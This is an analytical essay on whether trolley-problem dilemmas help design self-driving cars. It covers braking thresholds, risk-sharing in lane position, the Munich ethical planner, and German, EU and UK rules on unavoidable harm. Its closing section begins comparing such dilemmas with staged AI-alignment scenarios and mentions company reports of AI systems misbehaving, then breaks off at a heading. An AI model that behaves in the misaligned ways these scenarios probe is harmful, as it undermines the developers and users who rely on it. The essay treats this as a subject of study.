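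Roff's model requires the same kind of decision, because somebody has to set the rewards. She acknowledges this and wants engineers to be open about the objectives they choose. Her dispute with Keeling is therefore over whether trolley cases are a sensible way to choose those objectives.

One reason for doubt is that a trolley case might convince people that one death would be worse than another, but it would not show by how much. In the example, the car should brake only if the woman's death counts for more than one and a half times as much as the man's. Varying the numbers could help, for instance by asking how many people would have to be in the road to justify killing one bystander. But this works only if people treat a 20% risk of death as a fifth as bad as death, and they may not.

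Davnall makes a similar objection with the philosopher Barbara Fried's example of a city deciding whether to build a stadium. Any large building project carries a small risk of killing a worker. If the city asked whether it may trade a worker's life for sports entertainment, the answer would presumably be no, and it could never build anything. The real question is how much to spend on protecting the workers, and that question doesn't arise if the death is certain. Keeling could reply that a certain death is very bad but a tiny chance of one can still be acceptable. This saves his formula, but it means designers can't apply a flat prohibition from a trolley case to every small risk.

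In a 2025 book, the philosophers Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair defend trolley cases as a "laboratory of the mind", arguing that realistic detail would only hide the moral issue. As Hölzer observes, they have to bring the detail back when they advise policymakers, and one of their recommendations is that probabilities matter.

### Whether learned software could use the answer

Himmelreich's other objection is that trolley cases suit a car designed to follow explicit moral rules, but modern systems mostly learn their behaviour from data. Even if a philosopher finds the right rule, there may be no place in such a system to encode it.

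Keeling accepts much of this. Some philosophers have written what he calls collision optimisation algorithms, which take a description of a crash and return the permitted actions. One, by Derek Leben, compares everybody's chance of survival under each action and picks the action that gives the worst-off person the best chance. If swerving gives two people survival chances of 90% and 20%, and braking gives them 50% and 40%, the car brakes, because 40% is better than 20%. But a car can't list everybody's chance of survival if it can't determine how many people are present, and a neural network doesn't work through such a rule. Keeling calls the objection decisive against this use of trolley cases.

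Training a network on dilemmas would not easily solve the problem. Roff mentions researchers at Carnegie Mellon University who taught a drone to navigate by letting it crash over 11,500 times. Teaching a car about pedestrians this way would cause unacceptable injuries. Training in a simulator would avoid them, but the system might still behave unexpectedly in a case that differed from its training.

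Keeling replies that a moral theory can explain what makes an act right without being a procedure that anyone follows. A utilitarian may believe that the right act is the one that produces the most welfare, yet advise people to be kind and grateful rather than calculate welfare, because this produces more of it. Similarly, designers can use a moral principle without building it into the car. Engineers, philosophers and others could consult the principle when they decide what the system should optimise and how to test it.

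His example is a principle from the philosopher Frances Kamm. Roughly, it may be permissible to kill one person if the event that kills them also saves a larger number, but not if killing them is merely a means of saving the others. The principle permits turning a trolley away from five people and towards one, but forbids pushing a man in front of it. Paulo and Kirchmair imagine a similar case on the road. An empty car's brakes fail as it approaches five pedestrians, and the only way to stop it is to send a small automated car into its path, killing the passenger inside. The principle would forbid this too. A company that coordinates many cars could test its software to make sure it never sacrifices a passenger in this way, even if the software is a neural network and nobody expects the situation to arise.

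Keeling does not name a company that has used a trolley case in this way, so the benefit remains a possibility. He also admits that trolley cases will not help anyone build a car that is better at avoiding harm, and says that complaining about this is like criticising a hammer for being a bad screwdriver. This is a reasonable defence of trolley cases as a tool for moral philosophy, but he concedes a good deal to the distraction argument, because that tool was not needed for any of the failures in Tempe or the later crashes. Foot and Kamm had also worked out the distinctions he relies on before self-driving cars became popular as a subject. A design team could take them from the older literature, so a new dilemma about cars is worth the effort only if it adds something to the old ones.

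## Moral choices in ordinary driving software

Goodall and Himmelreich both think that trolley cases get too much attention, but neither concludes that engineers can ignore ethics. Even if a car never meets a trolley case, engineers must decide how much room it leaves a cyclist and when it slows down for a parked van. These decisions determine how the car's ordinary driving distributes the risk of harm among different people. If Goodall and Himmelreich are right, the distraction argument separates ethics from competence too sharply, because engineers make moral choices in getting a car to drive well.

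### What a better view is worth

Goodall takes his main example from a patent that Google received in 2015. An automated car has stopped behind a large truck that blocks its view of a traffic light. The truck may be waiting for a green light, or it may have broken down. The car could see the light from the left lane, but moving there carries small risks. The patent's method calculates a penalty for each bad event by multiplying its magnitude by its probability.

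| Bad event | Magnitude | Probability | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large truck hits the car | 5,000 | 0.01% | 0.5 |
| An oncoming vehicle hits the car | 20,000 | 0.01% | 2 |
| A vehicle coming up in the left lane hits the car from behind | 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 |
| The car hits a pedestrian who runs into the road | 100,000 | 0.001% | 1 |
| The car loses what a camera shows from its current position | 10 | 10% | 1 |
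| The car loses what another sensor shows from there | 2 | 25% | 0.5 |
| The move interferes with a right turn at the light | 50 | 100% if the car plans to turn, otherwise 0% | 50 or 0 |

The penalties add up to 8 if the car is going straight and 58 if it plans to turn right. The car should change lanes only if seeing the light is worth more than the total penalty.

Goodall warns that the magnitudes are only examples, but they show where a moral judgement enters the calculation. With these magnitudes, hitting a pedestrian is 10,000 times as bad as losing a camera view, so a 1 in 100,000 chance of hitting someone counts as much as a 1 in 10 chance of losing the view. If engineers raised the magnitude for hitting a pedestrian to 1,000,000, the total for a car going straight on would rise from 8 to 17, and the car might stay where it was.

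Another patent, from 2014, describes a car in the middle lane of a freeway with a large truck on its left and a small car on its right. To maximise overall safety, the car would edge away from the truck and towards the small car, presumably because hitting the small car would be less severe. Over millions of miles, truck drivers would have slightly fewer crashes and drivers of small cars slightly more. Goodall thinks this may well be legal but seems unfair, because it moves risk from one group to another without anyone's consent. Following distances can also shift risk. If a car leaves a longer gap behind heavy vehicles because they do more damage in a crash, a larger share of its crashes will involve small, cheap cars. Poorer people may be more likely to own these cars, so a setting that engineers chose purely for safety could put more of the risk on them.

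A harm-minimising car would choose to hit his helmeted motorcyclist. In everyday driving, similar reasoning could lead a car to pass cyclists 10 cm closer if they are wearing helmets, because they are more likely to survive a collision. Helmeted cyclists would then lose part of the benefit of wearing one. A better classifier would make this worse, since the car would spot helmets more consistently. Goodall's remedy for the original case, excluding some information from the decision, would work here too.

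### When a car should brake for a possible pedestrian

The simplest decision of this kind is whether to brake for something that may be a person. Let p be the probability that the car will hit a person unless it brakes. Let C_false be the loss from braking needlessly and C_hit the loss from a collision. Suppose that braking always prevents the collision, and that the loss from braking is negligible when a person is there.

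If the car brakes, its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false. If it carries on, its expected cost is p × C_hit. It should therefore brake when

p × C_hit > (1 − p) × C_false,

which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_hit).

If failing to brake when necessary is 999 times as bad as braking needlessly, the threshold for braking is a 1 in 1,000 (0.1%) chance that braking is necessary. At that threshold, the car is right to brake even though 999 out of 1,000 such stops will be needless.

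Needless braking mostly endangers people in and behind the car, whom Uber's action suppression favoured, while a collision hurts the pedestrian. The relative weight engineers give these harms therefore divides risk between the two groups. Engineers can't avoid this choice by treating hitting a person as infinitely bad, because the threshold for braking would then be zero and the car would brake for every shadow.

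Well-chosen costs don't help much if p is wrong. Suppose that in a certain kind of scene the software estimates p at 0.05%, but a person is really there 1% of the time. The car carries on because 0.05% is below the threshold. In 10,000 such scenes it will hit about 100 people, although its estimates imply only five. The expected cost of carrying on is really about 10 per scene, against about 1 for braking. Lowering the threshold could compensate for the error, but the car would then brake needlessly in other scenes where 0.05% was accurate, so it is better to fix the estimate.

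A calibrated p doesn't help much either if the costs are wrong. Suppose engineers set C_hit at 99 when it should be 999, perhaps because test passengers complained about a jerky ride. The threshold rises to 1%. When the software correctly reports 0.5%, the car carries on, and it hits 50 people in 10,000 such scenes. Its estimates imply exactly that number, so an engineer checking its predictions against the outcomes would find nothing wrong.

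Better perception makes the choice of threshold less important. A perfect detector would report only 0% or 100%, so every threshold in between would lead to the same decision. Even someone who cares mainly about fairness therefore has a good reason to work on competence. But no detector can detect what is hidden behind a parked van or predict with certainty what a child on the pavement will do next, so some uncertainty will remain and developers will still have to choose a threshold.

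### A German survey on sharing risk

Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, asked a representative sample of the public in Germany to make a choice much like the one in the lane-position patent. Each participant saw one of 29 traffic scenes in which a self-driving car was travelling between two other road users, and could slide the car left or right in 99 steps. Krügel and Uhl explained that a crash was very unlikely, that the car was more likely to hit whichever road user it was closer to, and that any crash would kill everyone involved. The overall chance of a crash was lowest in the middle.

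When the vehicles on both sides carried one person each, participants on average left the car in the middle, the best position for avoiding a crash. When the numbers differed, they moved it towards the vehicle with fewer people. In the scenes where the yellow car was empty, its distance from the fuller vehicle grew by about 2.3 steps for each one-unit rise in the ratio of passengers, so going from one-to-one to five-to-one shifted it by roughly nine steps. Participants accepted a slightly higher chance of a crash in return for a lower chance of the crash that would kill more people. They also gave a cyclist a little more room than a car with one passenger, though the difference was clearly significant only when the vehicle on the other side carried four or five people.

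The results were much the same when participants imagined themselves inside the yellow car, where leaving the middle raised their own chance of dying. Krügel and Uhl contrast this with Bonnefon and colleagues' finding that people want to ride in cars that protect their passengers, and suggest that the social dilemma may be weaker when harm is only a risk. That would matter for adoption, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because Krügel and Uhl asked where the car should drive, while the reluctance in the earlier surveys was clearest when people considered buying a car. Someone might sincerely think that a car should keep away from a full vehicle and still buy one that protects its owner.

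The sample is also less representative than it appears. Krügel and Uhl kept only the 1,807 of 4,104 participants who answered both comprehension questions correctly. In the empty-car scenes, participants who solved a well-known reasoning puzzle left more room for the fuller vehicle. If the excluded people were worse at such puzzles, the survey probably overstates how much the German public cares about passenger numbers.

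Still, the survey shows that a simple rule for emergencies leaves much undecided. Davnall's rule that a car should brake in a straight line may be right once a crash is imminent, but the position the car has already taken in its lane helps determine whom it is likely to hit.

### Planning software with a rule for sharing risk

Engineers at the Technical University of Munich and an ethics researcher there have built such choices into a planner. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe four steps, which the software repeats continually:

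1. It generates many possible paths and calculates the risk that each would pose to each road user. Risk here is the probability of a collision multiplied by the expected harm, on a scale from 0 to 1. Harm depends on things like speed, mass and the angle of impact, and on whether the person is inside a vehicle. The planner ignores age and sex.
2. It sorts the paths by whether they are acceptable. A path that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk, such as a tight overtake of a cyclist, is available only if there is no better option.
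3. It gives each of the best available paths a cost, which combines risk, travel time and comfort. If no path is fully acceptable, only risk counts.
4. It follows the cheapest path.

The risk part of the cost comes from this formula:

w_B × (average risk) + w_E × (inequality) + w_M × (worst harm) − w_B × (responsibility).

The average covers all road users. Inequality is the average difference in risk between pairs of them. The worst harm is the most serious injury that could result, however improbable. The responsibility term reduces the weight given to people who created the danger, for instance by breaking a traffic rule. Somebody has to choose each weight w.

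Geisslinger and colleagues ran the ethical planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, alongside a selfish planner that minimised only the car's own risk and a standard one that ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks for each group of road users, the car's own risks were similar under the ethical and selfish planners, but the risks to others, especially pedestrians and cyclists, were much lower under the ethical one. The simulated crashes were less conclusive, because the total harm to some people outside the car was similar under both planners. The researchers attributed this to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of crashes. They could not test the responsibility term, because the simulated traffic did not react to the car. In early 2023, TUM (2023) said that it had validated the software only in simulations and planned to test it on the road in a research vehicle.

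The researchers weighted the principles equally for these tests and left society to decide the proper weights. Equal weighting has surprising consequences. The table compares two paths that are equally quick and comfortable, with the same worst possible injury and nobody to blame. The risks are in arbitrary units.

| Path | Passenger's risk | Cyclist's risk | Average | Inequality | Total with equal weights |
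|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

With equal weights, the formula favours path B, which makes the passenger's risk five times as high without making the cyclist any safer. Philosophers call this problem the levelling-down objection to equality. The formula avoids it here only if the weight on inequality is less than half the weight on average risk. The planner compares many paths and would usually find one better than either of these, but the formula doesn't guarantee this. Even engineers who implemented the formula without error would need a moral argument to see what was wrong with it.

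Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) criticized the planner in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. According to Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, the objection was that the planner takes some ethical principles out of context and that these principles can directly oppose one another in certain scenarios. Such conflict does not by itself rule out the planner, since a weighted sum is meant to settle it, but somebody then has to defend the weights.

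Tolksdorf and colleagues instead criticize the planner for estimating everyone's risk using only what the car knows. The same encounter can be riskier for one party than for the other. If the front of one car hits the driver's door of another, the people in the second car are usually hurt worse. A driver being overtaken through a blind spot can't predict what the overtaking car will do, even if that car's sensors are tracking everything perfectly.

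One study tested a planner in 683 simulated scenarios with three settings, which minimised the car's own risk (selfish), other people's risk (altruistic), or the average of the two. Compared with the selfish setting, averaging raised the car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and cut the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. At one T-junction, the car turned left ahead of an approaching vehicle on the selfish setting but waited on the other two. The altruistic setting did worst overall, because it put the car at considerable risk without consistently protecting others much better than averaging did.

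These are changes in calculated risk, not in injuries. The other vehicles did not react to the car, and Tolksdorf and colleagues set by hand how uncertain the other drivers were about its movements. Their risk measure includes that uncertainty, so some of the improvement may come from the car being easier to predict rather than from fewer collisions. Even so, the trade looks good, and it did not require better sensors.

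### Crosswalks, left turns and everyday driving tests

In an article for The Conversation after the Tempe crash, Himmelreich recalls joining engineers at Stanford's Center for Automotive Research. He had expected trolley cases and was surprised that they spent their meetings on how a car should approach a crosswalk, which he had thought was easy. Human drivers do this every day by intuition, even when a parked vehicle hides part of the pavement, but an engineer has to specify the speed to which the car should slow.

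Any speed above walking pace leaves some chance of hitting a child who runs out at the last moment, but walking pace is far too slow for most journeys, so the engineer has to trade safety against mobility. The same is true of a left turn across traffic, where waiting for a very long gap holds up everybody behind the car, but accepting a short one puts some of the risk on oncoming drivers.

One person's habits at crosswalks hardly affect the national accident figures, but every car in a fleet behaves the same way when software drives it. As Himmelreich puts it, "Algorithms become policy." If a fleet approached crosswalks a billion times a year, a more cautious setting that added two seconds each time would cause about 556,000 hours of delay with one person in each car. Goodall cites US government figures that value an hour of travel time at $13.30 and the prevention of a death at $9.4 million.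 The delay would then cost about $7.4 million, so the setting would be worthwhile if it saved one life a year. With three people in each car, it would have to save three lives a year.

Goodall cautions that the government's $9.4 million figure is for comparing safety improvements and doesn't mean that anyone may pay that amount to kill somebody. The sum also doesn't show that the passengers lose time while the pedestrians gain safety.

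Engineers can't necessarily avoid these decisions by training a car to imitate people, because a network that imitates drivers well could also reproduce their discrimination. Himmelreich points to research in Portland which found that black pedestrians were passed by twice as many cars as white pedestrians before they could cross, and waited a third longer.

Even if driving software is held to the standard of a good human driver, it can be unclear what such a driver would do. *Being good (at driving)* (Fraade-Blanar, Favarò et al., 2025), a paper mostly by Waymo researchers, begins with Henry Bliss, who in 1899 became the first person in the United States to die in a car crash. He had just stepped off a streetcar in New York when he was hit by a car that was passing unusually close to it because of a parked truck. The driver broke no traffic law, but perhaps he should have expected passengers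 to step down and slowed before entering the gap. There is a similar question about whether the Waymo that hit a girl near a school in Santa Monica should have been going slower.

The paper reviews attempts to define good driving. Researchers have proposed that a good driver is courteous, assertive, predictable, fuel-efficient and many other things, but they don't agree on which qualities matter most. Formal models don't settle the question either. UN Regulation 157 includes two models of how a driver should respond to a hazard. When other researchers compared them with recorded human driving, one generally responded later than people did and the other earlier. A regulator who picks one of them as the benchmark for competence is also deciding how much risk other road users should bear. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues would judge driving by what road users can rightly expect of one another. This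 is openly a moral standard, though a company that sells rides has an interest in how people define it.

In *From driverless dilemmas to more practical commonsense tests for automated vehicles* (2021), De Freitas, Censi and colleagues propose a way of testing cars that tries to keep what is useful in trolley cases. They observe that we presume a person who passes a driving test has the common sense to behave decently in new situations, and argue that we should not presume the same of automated cars. They want to change the premises of the dilemmas substantially, but in a way that still reveals how a car behaves, and to include the revised dilemmas in tests on the rules of the road. According to Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *Driverless Dilemmas*, the aim is driving that is safe, predictable, reasonable, uniform, comfortable and explainable.

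A test in this spirit might put a delivery van in the car's lane, next to a solid line, with a cyclist coming the other way. The tester would record how long the car waited, how far it crossed the line and how much room it left the cyclist. These measurements are more useful to an engineer than a verdict on a trolley case because they come in degrees, and the same test would also show whether the car had detected the cyclist at all. However, the six qualities can conflict. Hard braking may be safe but uncomfortable, and a car that always put safety first would never go faster than walking pace. Testers would still have to decide how much of one quality to give up for another.

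### Whether these choices count as ethics

A sceptic might say that this stretches the word "ethics". Engineers who choose the safety margin for a bridge also trade money against lives, but we don't usually call that moral philosophy. If every setting in a car counts as ethics, attention to ethics can never distract from engineering, but only because we have defined the word so broadly.

Two engineers who agreed on all the facts could still reasonably disagree about the braking threshold, the car's position between a truck and a small car, or its speed past a school. They could hardly disagree about whether software should discard a pedestrian's past positions each time it relabels her, or whether a car should drive past a school bus that is letting children off. Most of the failures that investigators found in Tempe and afterwards are of the second kind. The contrast between ethics and competence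 therefore applies fairly well to the crashes, although Uber's rules on emergency braking are an important exception.

The sceptic can also point out that none of this defends trolley cases. Keeling distinguishes dilemmas in which somebody must come to harm from those of normal driving, such as how heavily to brake, and showing that the second kind matters doesn't show that the first does. Himmelreich himself concludes that "Extreme situations are a distraction." He and Goodall think such cases distract from other moral questions, among other things, and there is some recent support for that. According to a study of moral judgement in low-stakes traffic situations, reported by NC State (2025), much of the existing research has focused on high-stakes dilemmas, and everyday decisions remain underexplored.

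Geisslinger and colleagues report that an expert group advising the European Commission sees the dilemmas as an extreme case of ordinary risk, in which the probability of a collision has reached 100%. On this view, a good rule for sharing risk should also give a tolerable answer in a trolley case, such as Goodall's helmeted motorcyclist. Dilemmas could therefore help check a rule, but this check takes very little time. Choosing thresholds and weights requires data on crashes and injuries, and evidence of what people will accept at many levels of risk. If Krügel and Uhl are right that people become more altruistic when harm is uncertain, surveys about certain death will be a poor guide to what risks people will accept.

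Paulo and Kirchmair insist in their book, as quoted by Hölzer, that "we the people have to decide" whom a car should save in a dilemma. The case for public decisions seems at least as strong for the settings that cars use on every journey. Goodall borrows questions from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson for judging whether a risk is fair, including whether the people exposed to it have access to all the relevant information. A pedestrian at a crosswalk cannot know what threshold the approaching car will use.

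## What dilemma research contributed to law and policy

Lawmakers have already settled a few of these questions for the public. If their rules came from research on dilemmas and are useful, it is harder to argue that this research yields little. Germany is the best case to examine because its government recorded where its rules came from.

### Germany's rules on unavoidable accidents

The German transport minister appointed a commission of 14 experts, including philosophers, lawyers, engineers and a bishop, which first met in September 2016. It published 20 ethical rules in BMVI's *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), named after the ministry's initials. Four of them bear on dilemmas:

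- **Rule 5:** Designers should keep critical situations, including dilemmas, from arising in the first place.
- **Rule 7:** A car should accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to people.
- **Rule 8:** A choice between one human life and another depends too much on the situation for anyone to program an ethically unquestionable answer.
- **Rule 9:** Software must not distinguish between people by features such as age or gender, or "offset victims against one another". General programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable, but those who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who are not involved.

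The commission's members clearly knew the research on dilemmas. Eric Hilgendorf, who had written about automated cars in dilemmas, chaired its working group on unavoidable harm, and the philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin spoke to the members about the subject. But the commission also relied on a 2006 judgment of Germany's Constitutional Court, which held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others. The ban on using age cannot have come from the Moral Machine results, which appeared a year later and showed a strong preference for sparing the young.

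Rule 9 looks inconsistent because software that reduces the number of injuries will sometimes injure one person to spare several. The commission compared such software to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people but lowers everyone's risk before anyone knows who will be harmed. It thought minimising casualties could be justified in the same way if this reduced every road user's risk equally.

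That condition is hard to meet. Suppose a car must hit either three people walking together or one person walking alone. If it chose at random, each person would have a 50% chance of being hit. If it always hit the smaller group, someone equally likely to be any of the four would have only a 25% chance, but someone who always walks alone would have a 100% chance. The commission refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. Its members could not agree on whether a car may do so when everyone involved is already in imminent danger, and they recommended further study.

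The German cabinet adopted an action plan to implement the commission's results, as Traffic Technology Today reported. The federal government's bill on autonomous driving, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), followed and became law that July. It requires a system that avoids and reduces harm and puts human life above other interests. If the car cannot avoid endangering one life or another, the system must give them "no further weighting" (*keine weitere Gewichtung*) by personal characteristics. In its explanatory notes, the government credits the commission, cites rule 7, and adds that rules for individual dilemmas would always be incomplete, so the law sets only general limits.

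Under German law, a self-driving car may not choose between a child and a pensioner by age. But the law doesn't explicitly ban offsetting victims against one another, and it doesn't specify whether a car should hit one person or three, unless the general duty to reduce harm settles this. An interview with a commission member in TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving* is headlined "Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies", but somebody at the company may still have to decide in cases the law doesn't settle.

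### European, British, UN and American rules

The European Union has a similar ban. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the conditions for approving the driving systems of fully automated vehicles. When a risk to human life is unavoidable, the system may not apply "any weighting on the basis of personal characteristics of humans". It also may not put the lives of people inside the vehicle above the lives of those outside.

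Under the regulation, manufacturers are also supposed to take road users' vulnerability into account. An 80-year-old is more likely than a 20-year-old to die from the same impact, so a car that estimated vulnerability from age might follow this clause by breaking the one on personal characteristics. The clauses conflict less if "vulnerability" only means the difference between, say, a pedestrian and someone in a car. Even then, it is unclear how the rules apply to Goodall's helmeted motorcyclist, because a helmet affects vulnerability but isn't obviously a personal characteristic.

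These clauses take up three sentences in an annex with a dozen numbered parts, and nearly all the rest concerns competence. Several provisions address failures like those in the crash investigations. After a collision, the system must aim to stop, and it may not resume normal operation until a self-check or an operator has confirmed that the vehicle is safe. This requirement bears directly on the case of the Cruise car that dragged a woman along the road. The system must also anticipate pedestrians who are hidden from view, as the girl in Santa Monica was. For vehicles whose passengers may stand or travel without seat belts, the regulation normally limits jerk to 5 m/s³, the same figure Uber used in Tempe, though an emergency may justify exceeding it. In March 2026, the European Commission amended the regulation, including the rules on how manufacturers manage safety with their suppliers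 (European Commission, 2026).

The European expert group's report, *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020), came between the German commission and this regulation. Its 20 recommendations cover road safety, risk and dilemmas; data and algorithms; and responsibility (Jones Day, *European Commission Expert Group Issues Connected and Automated Vehicle Privacy Recommendations*, 2021). Even the part on dilemmas begins with reducing physical harm, preventing incorrect use through safe design, and setting standards for road tests, according to a group member's slides (Mladenović, *EU Commission Expert Group to advise on specific ethical issues raised by driverless mobility*, 2021).

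The group's chairman, Jean-François Bonnefon, had helped to create the Moral Machine and was the best-known researcher of such dilemmas. Studying them evidently did not stop him from working on safe design and testing, though dilemmas may have distracted other people.

The UK Government's *Automated vehicles* (2026) proposes ten principles for deciding whether a vehicle is safe enough to drive itself, and none of them specifically addresses dilemmas. It sets the standard at a "careful and competent" human driver. Most of the principles concern things like obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. One addresses how risk is shared, by "avoiding any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". That could apply to Goodall's worry about cars that edge towards smaller vehicles, and it applies even if no vehicle ever faces a trolley case. The consultation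 closed on 9 September 2026, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*.

The British document also describes a draft United Nations regulation on automated driving systems, which could come into force in early 2027. It would require a structured safety case, a safety management system and monitoring of vehicles in use, and has a similar "competent and careful" standard. The existing UN Regulation 157 goes further on emergencies by limiting when a car may swerve.

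In the United States, NHTSA asked companies to address ethical considerations as part of its 2016 voluntary guidance, but it dropped that item from its 2017 guidance. Its crash-reporting order and the recalls of Waymo, Cruise and Avride vehicles concern crashes and defects.

| Rules | Status | Unavoidable harm to people | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| German law, 2021 | In force | No weighting by personal characteristics | Driving unaided, recognising limits, stopping safely |
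| EU regulation, 2022 | In force, amended 2026 | No weighting by personal characteristics; passengers not put first | Detecting hazards, handling faults, recording data |
| UN Regulation 157 | In force | Evasive action only if at least as safe as braking | Keeping a car in its lane |
| British principles, 2026 | Draft | No specific rule | Careful and competent driving |

### How much the rules are worth

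Regulators have written a few rules about dilemmas and many more about competence. This is evidence against the idea that dilemmas distracted them, but it doesn't show that the dilemma rules do much good.

Freewheeling's *Why Doesn’t the AV Industry Care About the “Trolley Problem”?*, a blog post that defends the subject, points out that even rare trolley cases add up. It cites an estimate that people drive 12 trillion miles a year worldwide. At an illustrative rate of one trolley case every 12 billion miles, there would be 1,000 a year. If a good rule saved one life in each case, it would save 1,000 lives a year, compared with more than a million people who die on the roads each year. The bans on using personal characteristics might not save any, because they limit how a car may choose its victim without reducing the number of victims.

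Dilemma research has therefore done little to reduce expected harm. But a ban on discrimination is worth having for other reasons, just as a hospital should not allocate beds by social status even if no one died as a result. The ban also means engineers need not build software that estimates a pedestrian's age in order to rank her. The Munich planner described earlier already ignores age and sex. However, lawmakers could probably have derived the same rule from existing principles of equality, without a survey of millions of people about whom a car should hit.

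### Whether the problem is moral or political

In a passage Keeling quotes, Himmelreich objects that a trolley case calls for "an individual choice when what we in fact face is a social choice". People disagree about which moral principles are true, so a rule based on one philosopher's principles is unlikely to win broad acceptance. Himmelreich thinks society needs a compromise between people with different values.

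Keeling calls this the Wrong Question Argument. He agrees that the rules need broad acceptance, but thinks moral arguments can win it. Laws against theft and murder rest partly on moral arguments, and most people accept them. He also thinks acceptance isn't enough. In social choice theory, a procedure combines everyone's rankings of the options into one collective ranking, so people's preferences alone determine the result. If most people wanted cars to hit the poor first, such a procedure could recommend that rule, and we would still have a moral reason to reject it.

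That last point is convincing, but the comparison with theft is less so. Nearly everyone agrees that theft is wrong, while 14 experts who had spent months on the subject could not agree about sacrificing one person to save several. Keeling concedes that the problem has an element of social choice. Germany's lawmakers in effect split the problem by enacting the ban on using personal characteristics, for which they had strong moral and constitutional arguments, and leaving the disputed question open. Dilemmas helped to show where agreement ended, but they could not produce the compromise lawmakers reached.

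### Lawlor's rule against swerving

Trolley cases can produce a rule simple enough to use. In *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Lawlor (2022) argues that a car should not swerve to avoid a person or vehicle in its path unless it can do so without imposing risks on others. He thinks this holds even if one should divert the trolley so that it kills one person instead of five.

Suppose five people step into the road and a car can avoid them only by mounting the pavement, where it would kill one pedestrian. The number of deaths at stake is the same as in the trolley driver's choice, but Lawlor appeals to other differences, including who has moral and legal responsibility and the importance of "safe spaces". A pavement is an obvious example of a safe space, because people can relax there only if they can rely on cars to stay off it. Everyone who walks there would lose some of that security if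 software could send cars onto the pavement whenever that would mean fewer deaths.

Under the rule, five people with every right to be on a marked crossing might die so that one person on the pavement could live. But an engineer could apply it without estimating anyone's age or counting people behind an obstacle, which makes it far more practical than most answers to trolley cases.

Davnall reached nearly the same rule from the physics of tyres, so the dilemma was not strictly necessary to derive it. However, her argument weakens as cars improve because it rests partly on how little a car can know. Lawlor's reasons would still apply to a car with perfect sensors and control, so his argument adds something that better engineering cannot. UN Regulation 157 already restricts swerving, but nobody seems to have traced that restriction to his work.

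### Whether public preferences should decide

The Moral Machine offered another way to choose rules, by finding out what the public wanted. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2020), the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray argued that the Moral Machine's format had misrepresented people's wishes. Players had to choose which characters to spare and could not ask the car to treat them equally. When Bigman and Gray offered that option in their own studies, participants overwhelmingly wanted cars to ignore age, gender and status.

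Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) published a reply in the same volume. We can learn from both methods. Moral Machine players spared the young about three times in four, whereas they would have done so about half the time if most had been indifferent to age and picked at random. But a player who uses age to break a tie when the game requires an answer may still object to a law requiring every car to do so. Bigman and Gray's question is closer to the one legislators face, and their result agrees with the German and European bans. But "treat them equally" does not specify where the car should go, and its makers could comply by having it choose at random or always brake in a straight line.

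The British philosopher John Harris objects to the whole approach in *The Immoral Machine* (2020). As he reconstructs the argument, researchers discover what the public prefers, present this as public acceptance, treat acceptance as moral permission, and conclude that companies may program cars to spare some people and condemn others. He thinks every step fails. He is right that popularity doesn't make a rule permissible, a point Keeling also makes about social choice.

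Harris is less fair to the researchers' own view of policy. In their 2018 article, they wrote that policymakers need not follow the public's wish to spare children, but should be ready to explain why and to face a backlash if a car sacrifices a child. This gives the survey a modest but legitimate role as a warning about public reactions, rather than a source of moral authority.

### Mercedes-Benz and public trust

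In 2016, before the Moral Machine results appeared, a Mercedes-Benz executive announced that the company's cars would put their passengers' lives ahead of other road users', according to Freewheeling. The public reacted angrily, and the company retracted the statement a week later. Germany responded in a 2022 decree with what some lawyers call the "Mercedes rule", which forbids putting passengers' safety above other people's. The European regulation contains much the same rule.

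At least some people cared about the answer once a company gave one, but the episode doesn't show that they had wanted an answer beforehand, or that anybody refused to buy a Mercedes because of it. Bonnefon and colleagues' surveys suggest the announcement might even have appealed to buyers, who preferred cars that protected their passengers.

Dilemma research helps explain why companies keep quiet about how their cars would handle dilemmas. Joshua Greene, a psychologist and philosopher quoted in Freewheeling, notes that critics will attack a company for being willing to kill its passengers or for devaluing everyone else, so it has little incentive to publish its principles. A law can help because no company then has to defend the choice alone or lose customers to a rival that promises to protect them whatever the harm to others. This is probably the best practical case for legislating on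 dilemmas, and it would hold even if cars almost never faced one.

Such laws do not necessarily make people trust the cars. The British consultation cites a study by DG Cities, an urban innovation company, which found that raising the safety standard above that of a careful and competent driver could significantly increase public support. It also found that messages about the cars' safety features worked better than messages about human error. In six workshops for the transport department, members of the public described good driving in terms of anticipating hazards, staying aware of the surroundings and choosing a suitable speed, which are all forms of competence. But the organisers had asked about the general safety standard, so participants who cared about dilemmas may have had little reason to mention them.

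## Staged dilemmas and real incidents in AI alignment

Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Some of its best-known evidence comes from staged scenarios, artificial situations that researchers build to see how an AI system acts under conflict or temptation. These are open to the same complaint as trolley cases, that they are vivid and contrived and may draw effort away from ordinary errors. Crash investigations made it possible to check that complaint for cars. A similar check is now possible for AI because in 2026 AI companies began to publish regular accounts of their systems' misbehaviour, although the companies are mostly investigating themselves.

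The systems discussed here are large language models, neural networks trained on text to produce more text. Many now work as agents that run programs, browse the web and send messages with little supervision.

### Moral dilemmas as a benchmark

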